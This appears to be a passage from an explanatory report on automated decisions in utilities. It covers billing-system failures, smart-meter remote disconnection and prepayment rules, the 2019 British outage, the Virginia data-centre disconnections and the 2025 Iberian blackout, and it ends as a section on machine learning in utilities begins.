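The vendors were reluctant to accept blame. In July, as the city prepared a public statement, an Oracle representative wrote that his team had been "on the periphery of these issues". The department's director replied that the latest problem came directly from Oracle and had affected more than 4,000 customers. A spokesperson later said a change had gone into the live system before anyone verified it. Kubra said that responsibility in such a project rarely belongs to one party. The city also blamed all the parties but accepted that it was ultimately responsible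 to its customers.

This information was hard for outsiders to get. WTVR obtained its emails through public-records requests, but when The Richmonder, a local news site, asked for records, the city quoted $14,700 and warned that the documents would probably be heavily redacted (Moomaw, 2026, *The Richmonder tried to dig deep on DPU billing issues*). In September the city set out another round of repairs to make within 30 days. The latest published reports, from the autumn, do not show that it finished them, so the system's condition in November and December 2026 is unclear.

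### Letters, lawsuits and credit reports

British Gas began moving customers to another new billing system in 2006, ten years after the failure that had overwhelmed its telephone lines. Its parent company, Centrica, later sued Accenture, the consultancy that had supplied the system, for £182 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal was still deciding what the contract meant by a "fundamental defect". Recovering losses from a vendor may take a utility years, and its customers need correct bills straight away.

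British Gas sent bills and threatening letters to Lisa Ferguson after she changed supplier in 2006. When she sued for harassment, the company argued that people would take computer-generated letters less seriously than letters from a person. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2009 and let her claim proceed, pointing out that people program the computer and enter the information.

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power launched a new billing system in September 2013, and both the bills and the process for compensating customers went wrong. A lawyer whom the city had hired to sue the system's installer had also been representing a customer with a claim against the city, and he helped to arrange a friendly lawsuit that the city could settle on favourable terms. He and the utility's former general manager later pleaded guilty to bribery. Customers did receive refunds, but the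 lawyers on both sides of that first settlement were not independent of each other.

Beginning in 2010, a coding error reportedly led Duke Energy, a large American electricity company, to list about 500,000 customers who had paid their bills as late payers in data it sent to a credit-reporting exchange. Such an error is harder for customers to notice than a wrong bill, because a false credit record may stay hidden until a lender or another company refuses an application. Even then, the customer may never connect the refusal with an electricity bill.

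Regulators have sometimes imposed heavier consequences than Ontario's did. In 2015 Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, required the supplier npower to pay £26 million for failures in billing and complaint handling after it introduced a new billing system. Payments that large give a company a reason to delay a doubtful launch, but they come years too late to prevent the wrong bills.

### How often replacements go well

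There appears to be no reliable public count of how many billing replacements succeed. Newspapers report failures but give little coverage to smooth changeovers, so the cases here don't show how often replacements fail. Awards aren't reliable evidence of success either. Hydro One won an award from the designer of its new software in September 2013, a month after its exception backlog peaked.

A useful count would need a definition of success that customers would recognise. A replacement could count as a success if missing bills, long-running estimates and unresolved exceptions all returned to their previous levels within six months of the launch. Hydro One would have failed on missing bills alone, because it still had 47,100 accounts without bills in April 2014, eleven months after the launch, compared with 12,000 just before it. Regulators could collect these figures from every utility that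 changes systems, including those with no complaints.

They could also record whether a utility protected customers during delays. Longview, Washington, took longer than expected to switch to its new system and could not accept card, online or automatic payments in the meantime. KLOG's *City of Longview New Utility Billing System Still Temporarily Unavailable* reports that the city held back new bills, charged no late fees and disconnected nobody for non-payment during the delay. Customers would still have two weeks to pay once the bills went out.

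## Smart meters and remote disconnection, 2009 to 2026

Longview stopped disconnecting customers until its new billing system worked. Such a pause matters even more with smart meters, because the utility can disconnect a home without sending anyone there. A worker at the door might see medical equipment or meet a customer holding a receipt. Without that visit, a billing error can cut off a customer's supply before anyone outside the office notices the mistake.

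### How the meter measures and disconnects

An older electricity meter has a spinning disc that turns a set of dials. A smart meter measures voltage and current many times a second, multiplies each pair of measurements to get the power, and adds up the results over time to get the energy used. If a kettle draws 10 amps at 230 volts, its power is 2,300 watts, and running it for three minutes uses 0.115 kilowatt-hours. The meter keeps a running total and stores the energy used in each interval, often 15 or 30 minutes.

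A smart meter sends its readings to the utility by radio, mobile phone network or power line. In Britain one national network carries them to all the suppliers. A company owned by Capita ran that network until 2 November 2026, when a non-profit body called DCC2 took over, according to Sözcü's *Elektrik sayaçlarında büyük değişikliğe gittiler*.

Suppliers can also send messages to meters, for example to change the tariff or payment mode, as the UK Parliament's research office, POST, explains. Many electricity meters also contain a switch that can cut off the supply. For a *remote disconnection*, the billing program selects an overdue account, a second program looks up the meter at that address, and the network delivers the command. The meter checks that the command comes from an authorised sender and then opens the switch. This check helps keep intruders out, but it can't detect a mistaken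 debt or a database that lists the neighbour's meter at that address.

Prepayment can cut off a customer without any such command. The meter holds a credit balance, subtracts the cost of energy as the customer uses it, and opens the switch when the credit runs out. It can also deduct repayments for an old debt. Suppose a billing error creates a debt of £600, and the supplier switches the customer to prepayment and recovers £10 a week. The customer can afford to top up by £20 a week, so only £10 buys energy. If the home needs £15 of energy a week, the credit runs out on the fifth day, not counting any emergency credit. The industry calls this "self-disconnection", although the customer may have done nothing wrong.

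Remote control also helps customers. Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) points out that people with smart prepayment meters can top up from home and reconnect quickly, without keys or cards.

### California tests its new meters

PG&E began installing smart meters in 2007. By autumn 2009 the California Public Utilities Commission had received more than 600 complaints about unexpectedly high bills, nearly all from PG&E's area, and it hired Structure Consulting Group to investigate. The firm's *PG&E Advanced Metering Assessment Report* (2010) describes tests in a laboratory and in customers' homes. In the home tests, a meter passed if it was accurate to within 2%.

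| Home tests | New smart meters | Old mechanical meters |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 611 | 147 |
| Passed | 611 | 141 |
| Failed | 0 | 6 |
| Left out because of a malfunction | 2 | 1 |

Even if the sample of 611 meters had been perfectly random, finding no failures would not rule out a fault rate as high as about 0.5%, or some 15,000 of the 3.1 million electric smart meters PG&E had installed. Structure also left out two malfunctioning meters, and faults like those could matter to a customer.

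Structure reviewed 1,378 complaints and found more ordinary causes for the high bills. PG&E had installed many of the meters during a heat wave, while its prices were rising. Some old meters had deteriorated, and replacing any that had been running slow with accurate ones would have raised bills. PG&E still read the new meters in person for an average of 131 days after installation, so the usual reading errors continued. It confused customers further by cancelling bills and issuing new ones.

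According to Pleasanton Weekly's *Survey shows smart meter complaints coincided with recent heat waves* (2010), PG&E accepted the criticism that it had responded too slowly to customers and said the review confirmed that its readings were accurate. The evidence was weaker for the system as a whole than for the meters. Structure relied on PG&E's records, could not test the meters in the condition they were in when customers first complained, and used a small sample to trace readings through to bills. Como (2011), acting director of the state's Division of Ratepayer Advocates, still wanted the commission to establish what had caused the complaints and whether the system was accurate from end to end.

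### Appliances that can confuse a meter

Whether a meter passes a test depends on the electrical load used. A heater draws current in a smooth wave that follows the voltage. A dimmer switches the current on partway through each wave, causing a sudden jump that some meters measure inaccurately.

In 2017 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands reported testing nine electronic meters on loads such as heaters, energy-saving lamps, LEDs and dimmers. Five meters read much too high, the worst by 582%, and two read about 30% too low. The largest errors came from dimmers combined with energy-saving and LED lamps. The researchers suspected the current sensors, some of which respond to how fast the current changes.

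The industry replied that the laboratory loads were unrealistic for a home and that the meters met the legal standards. Later experiments partly support the first point. *Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors* reports readings that ranged from five times the energy used to almost nothing, but describes its combinations of loads as "perhaps not typically found in households". However, *Electromagnetic Interference from a Water Pump*, by ten Have, Hartman and colleagues, reports false readings with a shop-bought pump on a standard mains supply. Meeting the legal standards is a weak defence if, as the Twente researchers argued, the standard test doesn't account for appliances that distort the current.

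None of these experiments measured how many homes have the problem, and an error of 582% on one load can raise the whole bill by much less. Suppose a home uses 300 kilowatt-hours a month, including 12 for dimmed lamps. If the meter overcounts only the lamps, and by 582%, it records about 70 extra kilowatt-hours, and each monthly bill rises by 23%. An increase of that size would still pass California's 40%-to-200% test.

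The Californian and Dutch results are compatible, since a meter can pass the standard test and still give wrong readings with a dimmer. Structure did test smart meters with real appliances in some complainants' homes, by installing a second meter beside each one. But the second meter was digital too, so the same distorted current might have caused errors in both. A Dutch customer who doubted a meter could ask for an inspection, but had to pay for it if the meter passed the same standard test.

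### When a meter loses contact

A British smart meter that can't communicate with the supplier is in "traditional mode". It still measures use, but somebody has to read it or the supplier estimates the bill. *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026), from the UK energy ministry, DESNZ, counts 3.13 million such meters at the end of June, or one in 13 smart meters. Sustainability First's *Time to end the cruelty of back-billing and sort out smart meters* gave 3.2 million in 2023. The number has hardly fallen since then, but the share has fallen because Britain now has more smart meters.

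Poor signal is one reason some smart meters don't work in smart mode. Jackson (2026), in *Chameleon Tech Uses Home Broadband to Solve UK Smart Meter Connectivity Woes*, reports that over 350,000 hard-to-reach homes have connection problems. Some early meters also lost their smart functions when the customer changed supplier, and the industry has been moving them to the national network. Maintenance probably matters too. Ofgem's *Smart meter performance* shows that British Gas had 83.7% of its smart meters working in smart mode in June 2024 and 91.7% two years later. Another supplier, E (Gas and Electricity), was already above 97% in June 2024.

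For customers, the problem can last for years. Citizens Advice (2026), a British charity, reports that 1.2 million households have not received accurate bills as expected since getting a smart meter. Suppliers can charge customers, with or without a smart meter, for up to 12 months of unbilled use, even if the customer did nothing wrong. Sustainability First describes how OVO Energy, after a technical error, demanded back payments, reportedly of hundreds of pounds, from customers of its prepayment brand Boost. Those customers had chosen to pay in advance to avoid running up a debt. OVO waived the charge for vulnerable customers and some who already had debts, and gave the others 10% off.

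A fault in the central computers can also affect many meters at once. Charette reports in *Electricity Billing Issues for 300,000 Texas Residents After Software Upgrade Glitch* that a software upgrade at Oncor, a Texas network company, disrupted readings from about 330,000 meters over ten days. Some customers then received two months' charges on one bill.

Ofgem extended its automatic £40 compensation payments to smart meters from February 2026, and the government has consulted on making suppliers repair faulty ones within 90 days. Many working meters will also need to be replaced. In the second quarter of 2026, 53% of the smart meters that large suppliers installed in homes replaced other smart meters. Some of the old meters had worn out, and others were replaced to keep up with changes in communications technology.

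### Moving a home to prepayment from the office

A British supplier that wanted to fit an old-style prepayment meter without the customer's consent needed a court warrant to enter the home. Ofgem's *Extending protections on prepayment meters installed under warrant* (2025) notes that with a smart meter the supplier doesn't need to enter, so it needs no warrant. Remote switching therefore removed the magistrate's check, though that check may have been weak, since campaigners object that courts approve applications in large batches.

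In early 2023, after press reports that debt agents had ignored signs of vulnerability, suppliers agreed to stop forcibly installing prepayment meters and remotely switching smart meters to prepayment. Ofgem then had the suppliers in its compliance review reassess their customers. They found 1,925 cases, out of more than 150,000 accounts, in which a prepayment meter had been unsafe or impractical. Most resulted from human error or poor quality checks, such as agents not following procedures. One customer had to top up with cash but could not get to a shop because of mobility problems. Some suppliers had also switched meters remotely after failing to reach the customer, and had set repayment rates the customer could not afford.

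British Gas did worse in a separate investigation. Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026) describes an audit of 383 randomly chosen cases, covering both warrants and remote switches. Prepayment was unsafe or impractical in 40 of them, or 10.4%. At that rate, it would have been unsafe or impractical in about 21,000 of all 202,617 cases, give or take roughly 6,000. The figure for the other suppliers was under 2%. Part of the difference could be because those suppliers reassessed their own customers, while outside auditors examined the British Gas sample.

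Managers at British Gas had known about some of the failings from an external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021, but their fixes did not last. The company also made poor use of the data from its smart meters, which can report that a home has lost its supply. It monitored customers for loss of supply in the same way whether or not their meters were smart, and limited itself to four interventions a year for each customer. Ofgem said that some OVO customers who ran out of credit heard nothing from the company.

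### The rules of 2023 and their present state

Ofgem's stricter rules took effect on 8 November 2023. Ofgem counts switching a smart meter to prepayment without the customer's permission as an involuntary installation, just like fitting a prepayment meter under warrant. Before doing either, suppliers must try at least ten times to contact the customer and make a welfare visit, even though a smart meter can be switched without one. They must also add £30 of credit to each meter. They may not force prepayment on some households, including those with a child under two, a person over 75, or someone who relies on powered medical equipment.

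The first suppliers restarted in January 2024, after independent audits. News Anyway's *Ofgem says prepayment meter rules appear to protect vulnerable customers* (2026) reports that Ofgem's first evaluation, in October 2026, found an "indicative" 36% fall in severe self-disconnection, though Ofgem did not claim the rules caused it. Suppliers have applied the rules inconsistently. Household energy debt rose significantly after the 2023 suspension and has stayed high.

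That debt has increased pressure to change the rules. In autumn 2026 Ofgem let British Gas resume forced installations, months after the company agreed to a settlement worth up to £112 million, according to Eastern Eye's *British Gas allowed to force-fit prepayment meters again after £100m scandal settlement*. Ofgem's *New 'circuit breaker' strategy launched to help households* announces a review of the forced-prepayment rules, meant to protect vulnerable people while letting suppliers deal with rising debt. The 2023 rules remain in force during the review.

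### A restricted water supply in Richmond

In September 2025, several months before Richmond, Virginia, replaced its billing software, Lily Shin received a water bill of nearly $2,000, ten times her usual amount, and reported it. WTVR's *'It seems crazy': Richmond restricted woman's water flow over erroneous $3,000 bill* (2026) reports that the city's meter had been leaking. The city told her several times that it was working on the meter, but an employee closed the work ticket by mistake before anyone had credited her account. Late fees pushed the debt above $3,000. In early May 2026, Shin found a notice on her door saying that the city had restricted her water, and her mother said that it was coming out in drops.

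Richmond Department of Public Utilities' *Water Flow Restrictors* (2026) explains that a restrictor is a device installed on the customer's service line, so someone had to go to Shin's home rather than send a remote command. The normal procedure includes notices starting 90 days beforehand, a warning hung on the door, and a wait of at least five business days before installation. The visit did not help, presumably because the worker had an order to install a restrictor and no information about the dispute.

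The department said it did not intend to put restrictors on accounts that its staff were still working on. Her account may no longer have looked like one of these once the ticket was closed. The city cancelled the bill and removed the restrictor after a reporter called. Another customer, who had a leaking city meter, had agreed to a payment plan to avoid disconnection. He got his credit only after WTVR (2026) contacted the department.

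### Before the switch opens

A notice helps a customer correct a wrong bill only if it explains how to dispute the bill. The *Craft* ruling requires public utilities in the United States to give this explanation. Richmond's guide to restrictors tells customers to pay, set up a payment plan or apply for assistance, and gives a telephone number for questions, but it doesn't explain what to do if the bill is wrong.

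If a customer disputes a bill, the program that issues disconnections has to have a record of the dispute. A complaint should place a hold on the account that only a decision on the disputed amount can remove, so closing a repair ticket doesn't lift it. The program could also block disconnection automatically when the debt rests on estimated readings or when a bill is several times the usual amount. Either rule would delay some collections from people who do owe the money, but the utility can still collect after checking.

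Checks for vulnerable customers need recent information, because a record from two years ago won't include a new baby or a newly installed breathing machine. Ofgem now requires suppliers to reassess prepayment customers every year, but a utility should also check just before it switches anyone to prepayment.

Finally, a person with the authority to refuse should decide on each disconnection, with the bill history and any complaints on the same screen. If that person has to review 600 disconnections in an eight-hour day, each gets 48 seconds, and Skitka's experiments suggest that many people would follow the computer's recommendation. A manager can test this by adding a few accounts with known errors to the queue, with the switch disabled, and counting how many the reviewer stops. With prepayment, the person has to decide before the meter is changed to prepayment mode, because nobody will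 review the disconnection when the credit runs out.

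## Devices that disconnect by themselves, 2019 to 2026

A utility can delay cutting off a home while somebody checks the bill, but a generator's protection has to act immediately because dangerous voltage might damage the machine.

A modern grid connects thousands of wind farms, solar plants, rooftop panels, data centres and electric trains, each with its own protection settings. Manufacturers and owners choose most of these settings site by site to protect their equipment. Control room operators did not choose them as a set and often don't know what they are. Losing one solar plant has little effect on a national grid, but the grid can collapse if hundreds disconnect for the same reason in the same second.

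### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 p.m. lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, and the line was back in service within 20 seconds. Grids survive such strikes routinely, but this time 1.15 million customers lost power about a minute later. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) reconstructs what disconnected in between:

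| When | What was lost | MW |
|---|---|---|
| First second or so | Small generators sensitive to a sudden shift in voltage | 150 |
| | Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm | 737 |
| | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 |
| | Small generators sensitive to a fast fall in frequency | 350–430 |
| Next half-minute | Unexplained changes in supply or demand | 100 |
| After about a minute | First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 |
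| When frequency reached 49 hertz | More small generators, probably | 200 |

The grid operator, National Grid ESO, held enough fast reserve to replace 1,000 MW. It lost about 1,500 MW almost at once and nearly 2,000 MW by the end.

The small generators had sensitive settings for safety. If a fault cuts a village off from the national grid, a generator there has to stop, or it may keep wires live that repair crews believe are dead. The generator's protection can't detect the break directly, so it treats a sudden change in frequency or voltage as a sign of one. Some older units disconnected when the frequency changed by more than 0.125 hertz a second.

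How fast the frequency falls depends on how much power is missing and how much energy the grid's spinning machines store:

rate of fall = (f × P) / (2 × E)

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the missing power in MW, and E is the stored energy in megawatt-seconds. If E is 200,000, losing 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall at 50 × 1,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.125 hertz a second, which is exactly the limit. If wind and solar plants that add no spinning energy replace half of the spinning machines that store this energy, losing 500 MW has the same effect. As with the relay at Niagara in 1965, the setting was not updated as the grid changed.

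National Grid ESO knew about the limit and had kept its largest single risk, a group of generators near Saltend, to 969 MW that day. But Ofgem calculated that a fault on the lines from Saltend would also have tripped small generators nearby. The frequency would then have fallen fast enough to trip others, bringing the total loss to at least 1,600 MW. A similar outage could have happened that afternoon without any fault at Hornsea or Little Barford.

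The two large plants had separate problems. At Hornsea, the turbines' controllers reacted wrongly to the voltage disturbance. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes earlier without causing a loss of generation. The owner, Ørsted, already had a software update from the manufacturer, intended for problems at a higher output than the farm had yet reached. Ørsted had planned to install the update on 13 August but brought this forward to the 10th. At Little Barford, the turbine shut down because three independent speed sensors gave conflicting readings. Ofgem's preliminary view was that the lightning fault had disturbed the readings.

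When the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, relays cut off 892 MW of customers' demand. Demand on the national grid fell by only about 350 MW, so about 550 MW of small generation had probably disconnected too. A few of the generators the relays cut off were being paid to support the frequency. The scheme still worked, since the frequency began to recover within 200 milliseconds and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

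Nobody could fully explain the small generators' behaviour. New rules in 2010 and 2014 had required less sensitive settings on some of them, and Ofgem suspected that some owners never made the changes. Manufacturers may have programmed limits into other units' power electronics without the owner or the local network company knowing. Most network companies recorded small generators' output only every half-hour, too rarely to show which ones had tripped.

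The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each voluntarily paid £4.5 million. Two network companies paid £1.5 million between them for reconnecting customers before the grid operator told them to. Small generators accounted for between 1,300 and 1,500 MW of the losses, about as much as the two large plants together. Most of these generators did not need a licence, so Ofgem had little direct power over their owners. It recommended a review of how to set and enforce rules for small generators.

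### The trains that needed a technician

The fall in frequency also stopped 29 trains around London, even though their overhead wires still had power. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) traces this to software from the trains' manufacturer, Siemens, that shut down the drive when the frequency fell below 49 hertz. In the original design, the drive restarted by itself once the frequency rose above 49.5 hertz.

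Siemens had later worried that a driver might restart a train without knowing that it had a dangerous electrical fault, so it introduced a permanent lock-out that only a technician with a laptop could clear. Low supply frequency was one of the triggers. Drivers could restart seven trains that had the older version, but the other 22 had to wait for technicians, of whom there were too few. Train companies cancelled 371 services and cut short 220 more.

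A permanent lock-out makes sense for a damaged component, which normally affects one train, but a change in the grid's frequency affects every train at once. In this case, requiring a person to approve the restart added delay without improving safety. The Office of Rail and Road concluded that the software worked as designed but that nobody had explicitly intended the whole fleet to respond that way. Siemens accepted that a brief fall in frequency should not have triggered a permanent lock-out.

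### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, an American grid suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. The regional grid operator, PJM, places the event in the area of Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia's large cluster of data centres.

NERC's *Incident Review* explains that a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Protection equipment disconnected the line, then switched it back on several times in case the fault had cleared. This is normal practice because many faults are temporary, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls off. Here each attempt failed, so the area had six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds but took the voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal.

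Data centres have backup systems that take over the moment the voltage dips. Many use batteries and return the site to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and usually need somebody to switch the site back. Some sites also count the dips and, after three within a minute, stay on backup power until a person reconnects them. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach.

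Data centres disconnected about 1,260 MW of demand from the grid at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not reconnect it for hours. The utility's equipment had switched the line back on in case the fault was temporary, and the data centres' equipment treated the repeated dips as a sign that the grid was unreliable. Nobody had compared the two responses, although each was reasonable on its own.

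With less demand, the frequency rose slightly and the voltage reached 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise it. They had time to do this because the disturbance did not spread.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another line in northern Virginia out of service. PJM reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These figures add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM gives a total of about 3,800 MW and doesn't explain the difference. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, but it is worrying that the first disconnections caused more.

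A PJM official said the data centres were "too sensitive" and should have stayed connected. Shalin Savalia, a data-centre engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in his own name in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, replied that no individual setting was wrong, but nobody had coordinated them. I think both are right. A data centre loses almost nothing by moving to a battery and a great deal if its servers go down, so each owner has good reason to choose a sensitive setting, and the grid operator has to deal with the combined effect. In July 2026 data centres were still not subject to NERC's reliability standards, so NERC could not penalise their owners for disconnecting.

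### Reactive power and voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal also involved rising voltage, and reactive power explains how it spread. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows into the electric and magnetic fields around wires and coils and back out in every cycle. This back-and-forth flow is called *reactive power* and is measured in megavars (Mvar). It does no lasting work, but it strongly affects voltage. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power.

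A power line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. Suppose a long line supplies 100 Mvar however much current it carries, and absorbs 160 Mvar at full load. Absorption is proportional to the square of the current, so at half load the line absorbs only 40 Mvar. It has gone from absorbing a net 60 Mvar to supplying a net 60 Mvar, so a sudden loss of demand can push voltage up.

Spain had three main ways to absorb excess reactive power. Conventional power stations could adjust how much they absorbed. Solar and wind plants absorbed an amount in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A solar plant that absorbs 20 Mvar while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar after cutting its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. The third way was to connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

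A generator that disconnects because of high voltage stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for the others. Suppose the voltage is 434 kilovolts (kV) and four plants are each holding it down by 2 kV. Plant A disconnects because of a fault, and the voltage rises to 436 kV. That is plant B's limit, so B disconnects and the voltage rises to 438 kV. Plant C disconnects at that level, which raises the voltage to 440 kV, and plant D disconnects too, although only plant A had a fault. Plants B, C and D would have stayed connected if a reactor that absorbed as much reactive power as plant A had been connected before B reached its limit and disconnected.

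### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes such a cascade. The resulting blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first that the panel attributed to excessive voltage.

Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. This left little room between Spain's limit and the voltage at which generators would disconnect. The voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. Power flows later began to oscillate, and the Spanish and French operators calmed them with an agreed procedure. The procedure also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage.

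| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first loss began when a generator's transformer tripped and the plant stopped absorbing reactive power. The three groups of losses totalled 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. Small generators, including household solar panels, were also disconnecting, so the homes they had supplied drew more power from the main grid. This further reduced the load on some lines and raised the voltage again. Portugal was also blacked out, although nothing there had disconnected before 12:33:18.

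The general mechanism is well supported, but some details are uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that some plant owners had no recordings of the fault, so investigators could not establish why their units tripped. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to show the exact order of events. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, but without recordings, investigators can't always tell whether a plant disconnected too early or at the right moment.

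### Why cutting off customers could not help

Automatic load shedding also operated in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. It had worked in Britain because the problem there was a shortage of power, which reducing demand corrected. In Spain, high voltage was causing generators to disconnect one after another, and this cascade was well under way by the time the frequency had fallen enough to trigger load shedding.

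Load shedding may have raised the voltage further. Cutting off a district reduces the flow on the lines that serve it and removes equipment that was absorbing reactive power. The panel therefore recommended redesigning load-shedding schemes to deal with fast changes in voltage as well as frequency.

### What people still did by hand

Part of the trouble in the blackout came from work that Spain had not automated. Operators connected and disconnected the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and connecting reactors had helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. At that point about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators could not connect the rest in time because each manual operation took time.

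Operators had 19 seconds between the first group of losses and the second, and one second between the second and the third. Even an operator who understood the problem immediately would have had to choose a reactor and finish switching it in before the voltage rose further. Automatic reactors might have interrupted the cascade, as in the example with four plants. They would have needed careful design, because a simple switch could have connected and disconnected them repeatedly as the voltage swung that morning.

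The solar and wind plants also had too little automatic voltage control. They disconnected by themselves when the voltage was too high but did not adjust themselves to bring it down. The panel's findings suggest a narrower criticism than the doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable power that The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) describes. Modern plants can help to control voltage, but Spain's operating procedure did not yet use renewables for this, and some conventional power stations did not provide the control required of them.

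Nobody can approve each disconnection at this speed, because a generator might burn out before anyone in the control room read the request. As with any relay, the last human decision is the choice of setting, so somebody needs to check the setting and take responsibility for it then.

### Who was responsible in Spain?

ENTSO-E's panel left the question of liability to national authorities. Its 49 members came from grid operators and regulators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* shows that they included one expert from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and three from the Spanish regulator, the CNMC. People from unaffected countries led the work, but two of the organisations that later blamed each other had helped write the technical account.

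At a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, Red Eléctrica's president, Beatriz Corredor, said the operator "did not fail". According to El Periódico's *Competencia reprocha a Red Eléctrica no haberle avisado antes del apagón* (2026), she argued that it had run the grid up to 300 times with as few power stations assigned to control voltage as on the day of the blackout, and that the blackout would not have happened if generators had met their obligations. She also said the CNMC should have detected and punished the generators' failures. The CNMC's energy director, Rocío Prieto, replied that her agency investigates after the event and that Red Eléctrica should have reported those failures.

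The large power companies blamed Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that their association accused the operator of ignoring earlier warnings and of running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large spinning machines that help to steady voltage. This doesn't necessarily contradict Corredor, who was counting the stations assigned to control voltage, perhaps over several years. But 300 uneventful days don't prove that the margin was adequate, because conditions on those days may not have tested it hard enough.

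Corredor said the CNMC had been warned since at least 2020 that its voltage-control procedure was obsolete, and Prieto said no other procedure had taken so long to revise. According to ENTSO-E, the old procedure required conventional generators to meet their reactive power target only 75% of the time, with no financial consequence if they missed it. A plant could therefore miss its target for six hours a day and still comply, even if those were the hours when the grid most needed voltage control.

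In April 2026 the CNMC, Spain's competition watchdog, began formal proceedings over the 2025 blackout. González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, quotes the CNMC as cautioning that the proceedings did not in themselves attribute the cause to the companies. A month later El Periódico reported 66 proceedings, some of which concerned days other than that of the blackout. Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica faced a possible fine of up to €60 million, partly over an alleged error in scheduling power stations.

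By 3 December 2026, more than 19 months after the blackout, the CNMC had calculated its first fines but not yet sent them to the companies, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). These were for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español lists three cases as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company. The oil companies Repsol and Moeve had also announced compensation claims of €175 million and €50 million respectively, but González notes that it was difficult to work out whom to sue.

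### Checking the settings beforehand

An owner can show that a device protects the equipment behind it, but somebody also has to test how thousands of devices respond together. The tester could replay the six voltage dips of July 2024 to check whether a data centre stays connected, or simulate a rise in voltage at a solar plant with all its neighbours included. The tester needs the actual settings, including any that the manufacturer has hidden in the software. The plant also needs a recorder with an accurate clock so that investigators can check its behaviour after a real fault.

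The tester should also be independent of the owner. National Grid ESO had relied heavily on Hornsea's own certification that it met the rules, and on the owner's assurance that a major refurbishment had not affected Little Barford's compliance. Ofgem told National Grid ESO to improve these checks, and asked the industry to consider speeding up an existing programme to change small generators' settings. The Office of Rail and Road listed a software patch to prevent the trains from locking out permanently after a fall in frequency.

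Spain approved a new voltage-control procedure in July 2025, less than three months after the blackout. It includes renewable plants in voltage control and introduces penalties for generators that don't contribute. According to Digital Substation, ENTSO-E's panel made 21 recommendations, covering voltage control, protection settings and regular tests of restarting a dead grid. In October 2026 the CNMC warned that Spain's restoration process had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

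In the United States, NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024. Its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concludes that NERC must act now on the risks from data centres. Texas has moved faster, and its rules requiring large users to stay connected through brief disturbances took effect on 1 August 2026, according to Power Magazine. Six days before the July 2026 event in Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to write compulsory standards for data centres and similar users. The first are due by 31 December 2026, but PJM doesn't expect the requirements for staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances until 2027.

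## Machine learning and AI agents in utilities, 2023 to 2026

The relays in Spain and the data-centre controls in Virginia followed settings that an engineer could look up, even if nobody had compared them. Machine-learning models often have no such settings. Utilities already use these models to forecast demand and inspect equipment, and are testing language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as assistants for control-room staff.

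### A program without a written rule

California's billing check accepts usage between 40% and 200% of last year's figure. A person can read that rule, work out which errors it will miss and change the limits. A machine-learning model starts as a general formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds it past examples and changes the weights until its answers come close to the recorded ones. There may be millions of weights, and no single one corresponds to a rule such as "reject anything above 200%". Engineers have to test the model on an unusual account to find out how it treats one.

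Such tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. The model still produces an answer under conditions that never appeared in its training data, usually with no warning that the answer is a guess.

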